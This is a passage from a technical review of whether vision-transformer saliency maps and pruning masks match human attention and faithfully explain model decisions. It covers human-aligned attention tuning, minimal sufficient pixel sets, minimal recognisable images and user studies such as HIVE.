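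The training directly rewarded the kind of map that the test measured, so a large improvement is not surprising. The transformer's accuracy also rose in a more human-like way as more of the clicked regions came into view, which the training had not rewarded. This is some evidence that the network's use of the image changed as well as its map. But Fel and colleagues did not remove the regions that the new maps marked, so they measured the maps' agreement with people, not their faithfulness to the model. They also did not test token-selection masks.

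Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tuned a trained vision transformer on 10,000 SALICON images, changing only the weights used for self-attention. The loss was

L = L_distill + L_KL

L_KL penalises differences between the model's attention rollout and the human map, while L_distill penalises differences between the model's final class token and that of the original model. As a control, Knights trained a second model on the same human maps but paired each map with the wrong image, so the model could learn people's general preference for the centre but not what they looked at in each image.

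The tuned model agreed with people better than the original and the control did on all five measures, so centre bias cannot explain the whole improvement. Its accuracy was essentially unchanged on ordinary photographs, distorted ones and a set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The table shows three tendencies that Knights examined in the attention maps. The first two rows give differences in attention per unit of area, and a lower value in the last row means more concentrated attention.

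| Tendency | Original | Control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over other objects | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Preference for small objects over large ones | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of attention, in bits | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

All three moved towards the human values but remained far from them. About half of the change in the preference for people and animals also appeared in the control.

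The human maps used for training favour small objects, so a model that only learned to reproduce them would also switch from preferring large objects to preferring small ones. This weakens Knights's argument that the switch is hard to explain as copying and suggests a genuine change in the model's representations.

The procedure did not work for every architecture. When Knights applied a similar method to ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps, the correlation with human data fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

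Even for the vision transformer, whose accuracy did not change, the tuned maps may not explain its decisions any better. L_distill trains the model to preserve its final class token, while L_KL trains it to make its attention map more like a human's. The model could satisfy both by changing its attention while still relying on the same evidence, which would make its maps more plausible but no more faithful. Knights measured agreement and accuracy but did not test faithfulness, and the study used attention maps rather than masks.

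An experimenter could test this by changing the content of the patches that people looked at, doing the same to an equal number of other patches, and rerunning both the original and the tuned model. If the tuned model's answers depended more on the patches people looked at than the original's did, the training would have changed what the model relied on. If both models responded alike, the training would have changed only the map.

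## Can people recognise the object or predict the model's answer from the kept patches?

People may be able to recognise an object from the patches a model kept, even if they look at different patches themselves. An experimenter can test this by showing people only the kept patches and asking what the object is, or what the model answered. The two questions have different correct answers whenever the model is wrong. Researchers have asked people similar questions about image fragments and heatmaps, but none of the studies below used masks from a pruned vision transformer.

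### Pixels that are enough for a network

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels on which a classifier stays confident. These are minimal sufficient sets like those of Shitole and colleagues, but they use a fixed confidence threshold and are made of single pixels instead of patches. Carter, Jain and colleagues replaced the pixels outside the set with the average colour.

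The search hides pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, until the whole image is hidden. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. A large photograph would need about four billion runs of the network, so the ImageNet search uses gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels to be 99% confident, or about 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. On ImageNet, the convolutional network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% to be 90% confident. Many of the pixels it needed lay near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

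Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the highest-ranked pixels. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People classify about 94% of the complete images correctly, and guessing would give 10%. The networks lost almost no accuracy with 5% of the pixels. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8%, compared with 95.2% on whole images.

Much of this gap also separates one network from another:

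| Who classified the 5% subsets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 for which the search chose the pixels | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet18 from a different random start | 25.8% |
| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |
| People (subsets from three networks) | 19.2% |

The people did only seven to ten points worse than networks that had played no part in choosing the pixels. This comparison is rough because the people saw a small sample of images. Still, the search clearly found pixels that suited one network, so the result does not show that networks in general can recognise objects from pixels that people find unrecognisable.

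Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets nevertheless contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained on 5% subsets reached 92% to 95% accuracy on the subsets of new images. But the search had used the first network's answer to choose the pixels, so the choice could reveal that answer. One of their own results suggests this, since a ResNet20 trained on the pixels chosen for ResNet18 scored 94.9%, higher than the 92.5% that ResNet20 reaches on complete photographs.

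Their control with random pixels is better evidence, because a random choice of pixels cannot reveal the answer. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image's pixels were right 50% to 54% of the time, so sparse pixels carry a good deal of information about the class. The volunteers received no training images, so they could not learn to use this information.

The experiments with people did not include a vision transformer. Carter and colleagues ran the ImageNet search on ViT-B, and the example subsets look just as meaningless, but they reported no average size. A pruning mask should be easier to read than any of these subsets because it keeps whole patches. A mask of 67 patches shows 34% of the photograph. The volunteers reached 40.0% accuracy at a similar share, but this is a poor guide to how people would do with the mask, because the volunteers saw scattered pixels from tiny images.

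### The smallest fragments that people recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, chose image fragments by whether people could recognise the object in them. They repeatedly cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. A minimal recognisable image is the last fragment in which at least half still succeeded.

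Recognition dropped sharply just below that size. If 90% of people recognise a fragment and 20% recognise a slightly smaller version, the recognition gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for the computer vision models of the time on the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lack.

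*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* challenges this conclusion, because people's responses had determined which fragments both humans and models saw. It repeated the search with a convolutional network, BagNet-33, in place of the participants. At each step the search kept the crop the network recognised best, and stopped when every smaller crop fell below a probability of 0.5. The network's gap on fragments chosen this way was 0.99.

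The two gaps are not quite on the same scale, because the human figure is a share of people, who differ from one another, while the other is a single network's probability, which can jump from near 1 to near 0. The experiment still shows that a network can also depend on small details, and that these need not be the details people depend on. Two other studies support this. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch (2020)* found that people usually could not recognise the smallest patches a network recognised, and that the network also failed suddenly when the patches shrank a little. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks (2019)* found that the minimal images of networks differ from those of people in size and location.

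Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with a vision transformer, although on video, in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*. They divided each of 36 short clips of people working in kitchens into four smaller corner crops, then did the same with every crop that at least half of the viewers recognised. The study had 4,360 participants. The model was Side4Video, which adds a small trainable network to a frozen ViT-B.

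Just below the minimal size, human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the type of action. The model's average confidence in the correct verb changed much less, ranging from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall.

This difference is probably exaggerated. The researchers again chose the crops by human performance, so a drop for people was built into the design. The model's confidence may also have started too low to fall much. For half of the clips, another model's five best guesses had not included the correct action. For "peel" and "serve", which occurred only among these hard clips, Side4Video's confidence changed by less than a tenth of a point. People also had to name both the object and the action, while the model only had to identify the verb.

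Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues outlined the hands, the handled object and the surrounding objects in each clip, then measured how much of each the crops removed. The handled object lost an average of 14.4% of its original visible area when cropping turned the model's answer from right to wrong, and almost as much, 13.2%, when cropping turned a wrong answer right. The losses for the surrounding objects differed more, at 9.7% in the first case and 5.9% in the second. People failed when the handled object had lost about 24%.

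In one clip of someone putting something down, the model's confidence rose from 39% to 56% after a crop that left less than 2% of the object visible. These are correlations, but they suggest the model relied heavily on the surroundings. If so, a faithful mask for this model might keep the sink and the worktop, and a viewer might not recognise the action from it.

### What an unreadable mask can reveal

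A mask that makes no sense to people may accurately reflect a fault in the model or its training data. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists tended to add a ruler when they already suspected cancer. They also found that Inception v3 could recognise some traffic lights from pixels of sky alone. They warn that explanation methods designed to match human expectations could hide such problems.

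However, an unreadable set of pixels does not prove that the network relies on a shortcut. The network made its original decision from the whole image, and the pixels are only known to be enough for that decision when the rest is hidden. The search may also select pixels because of oddities in how the network responds to an almost empty image. On CIFAR-10, the networks were on average slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full images.

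Replacing the sky in complete photographs would test whether the network used the sky. If the replacement lowers the probability of "traffic light" in several networks trained separately on the same photographs, the cause is more likely the data than a peculiarity of one network.

Carter and colleagues got larger subsets when they averaged the outputs of several networks, because the average had to draw on signals from more than one of them. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing also enlarged the subsets. They take larger subsets as a sign of more meaningful content, since people did better with more pixels, but they did not show people the subsets from these models.

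### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A readable mask has the opposite risk, which is that people trust the model because the picture looks sensible. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. (The first author is not the Kim who compared image tokens in LLaVA-1.5.) They used four explanation methods:

- Grad-CAM, the heatmap method described earlier.
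- BagNet, which adds up evidence for each class from small regions and shows it as a heatmap.
- ProtoPNet, which matches regions of the image to patches from training photographs.
- ProtoTree, which arranges such matches in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. For the two heatmap methods, they also chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so participants could not rely on their own knowledge. The table shows the results for bird photographs. Guessing would give 50% in the agreement task and 25% in the others.

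| Measure | Model's answer | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model | Right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the model | Wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class | Right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class | Wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Chose the model's prediction | Right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not tested | not tested |
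| Chose the model's prediction | Wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

Participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps believed the model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they did not test participants with random heatmaps or with no explanation, so some participants may have tended to believe the model whatever they saw.

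BagNet's results show that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants only had to find the strongest of four heatmaps to predict its answer. They chose correctly only about half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, apparently because the heatmaps looked alike.

Better coverage of the object did not help either. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well Grad-CAM heatmaps located the object. In a version with ImageNet photographs, showing participants the correct class name slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have led people to favour maps that covered the object, though coverage may be a poor guide to the correct choice.

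*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers (2023)* criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for presenting prototype explanations differently from how the models use them. These objections apply mainly to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and less to the heatmap results.

A viewer could not rely on the size of a sufficient set alone as a warning of errors. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite with different networks and a different search.

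### Later studies of prediction

More recent studies have varied what people have to predict. In *Disentangling Hallucinations (2026)*, 200 participants each saw 31 images with heatmaps and chose the class they thought the model was focusing on. Each image contained at least two different objects, so recognising a single object was not enough. However, the correct answer was the class the researchers had made the heatmap for, not the model's decision. The task therefore tests whether a heatmap points clearly to its intended object.

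*MorphoSHAP (2026)* describes a study with 43 participants that comes closer to testing a binary mask. Participants saw a heatmap beside an image with everything outside the highlighted area masked out. Every method revealed the same area, so none had the advantage of showing more of the image. But participants were again asked to name the object, not to predict the model's answer. They later saw the whole photograph and its label and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation, which measures plausibility.

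In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a second network to separate the patch tokens of six vision transformers into features, patterns that respond to particular image content. Participants studied examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. The analysis included 377 people after quality checks. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a ViT-B trained on labelled images, about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

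In a related task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these were among the hardest to locate and describe. Confidence is therefore weak evidence that a person understands a model.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older kind of test, in which people saw examples of a feature and chose which of two new images activated it. When nearly uninformative images replaced the most useful examples, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Studies of masks need a similar control, because people may predict correctly without getting the information from the mask.

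A mask can look useful because people recognise the object in it, even if they learn nothing about the model. Suppose a pruned model classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and its masks always leave the object recognisable. Someone who names the object they see in each mask will predict the model's answer correctly for those 80 photographs but wrongly for the 20 it misclassifies. A study should therefore report results separately for the misclassified photographs, and compare the model's mask with a central mask of the same size and with the whole photograph.

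HIVE's distinction task would not work for a pruning mask, because the mask is not specific to a class. If the model mistakes a gull for a tern, the mask may show the same bird whichever answer a viewer considers. The agreement task would still work, and would show whether masks help people reject wrong answers or only make them more willing to accept any answer.

### Summary, evidence or neither

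Jacovi and Goldberg explain why people can draw false conclusions even from an accurate record of what a model selected. People assume that someone highlights words for a purpose, and they carry this assumption over to models. They may read a highlight as a summary meant to preserve whatever might matter to a later decision, or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a real Amazon review of a book holder and two invented models. Both models classify the review as positive, but one highlights only the word "nice" and the other highlights the main points for and against the product. The second highlight looks like a summary, so a reader may think the model weighed those points. The first looks more like a justification for a choice the selector had already made. A customer who thinks the product's sturdiness should have counted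 can't tell from the single word whether it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that an explanation must be faithful and also match what people assume about how the model produced it. Making the explanation more convincing does not solve the problem. They consider this an ethical issue, because a person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right.

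DynamicViT selects patches to reduce computation while keeping its accuracy. Pruning masks like this are not designed to help people recognise the object or predict the model's answer, although people are likely to assume they are. The table compares the assumptions behind each interpretation with what DynamicViT's final mask guarantees.

| What a viewer may assume | Reading | Does DynamicViT guarantee it? |
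|---|---|---|
| The kept patches support the answer | Evidence | No. It must keep 67 patches even if fewer are relevant |
| The model chose them after deciding | Evidence | No. It chooses them partway through |
| They are enough for the answer | Both | No. This needs a test that removes the others at the input |
| The model chose them without regard to the answer | Summary | No. The selector learns from the classification task |
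| The model chose them before deciding | Summary | No. The class token may already favour an answer |
| They contain everything that the model used | Summary | No. Dropped patches may have passed on information |

Some of these assumptions may hold for a particular image, but we cannot establish them from the mask alone. The fourth and fifth also fail if the selector makes the hidden early decision that Jacovi and Goldberg call "predict, select, predict".

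Misreading a mask matters when people act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a developer who uses highlights to sort errors into those where the model used the wrong part of the input and those where it used the right part but misclassified it. Suppose DynamicViT labels a gull as a tern and its final mask shows only the bird. The developer might conclude that the model used the right patches and needs more training on similar birds. But if patches showing waves had influenced the class token before the network dropped them, the developer would be trying to fix the wrong problem.

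A more accurate caption would be "The network processed these 67 patches in all 12 blocks and dropped the other 129 after three, six or nine blocks."
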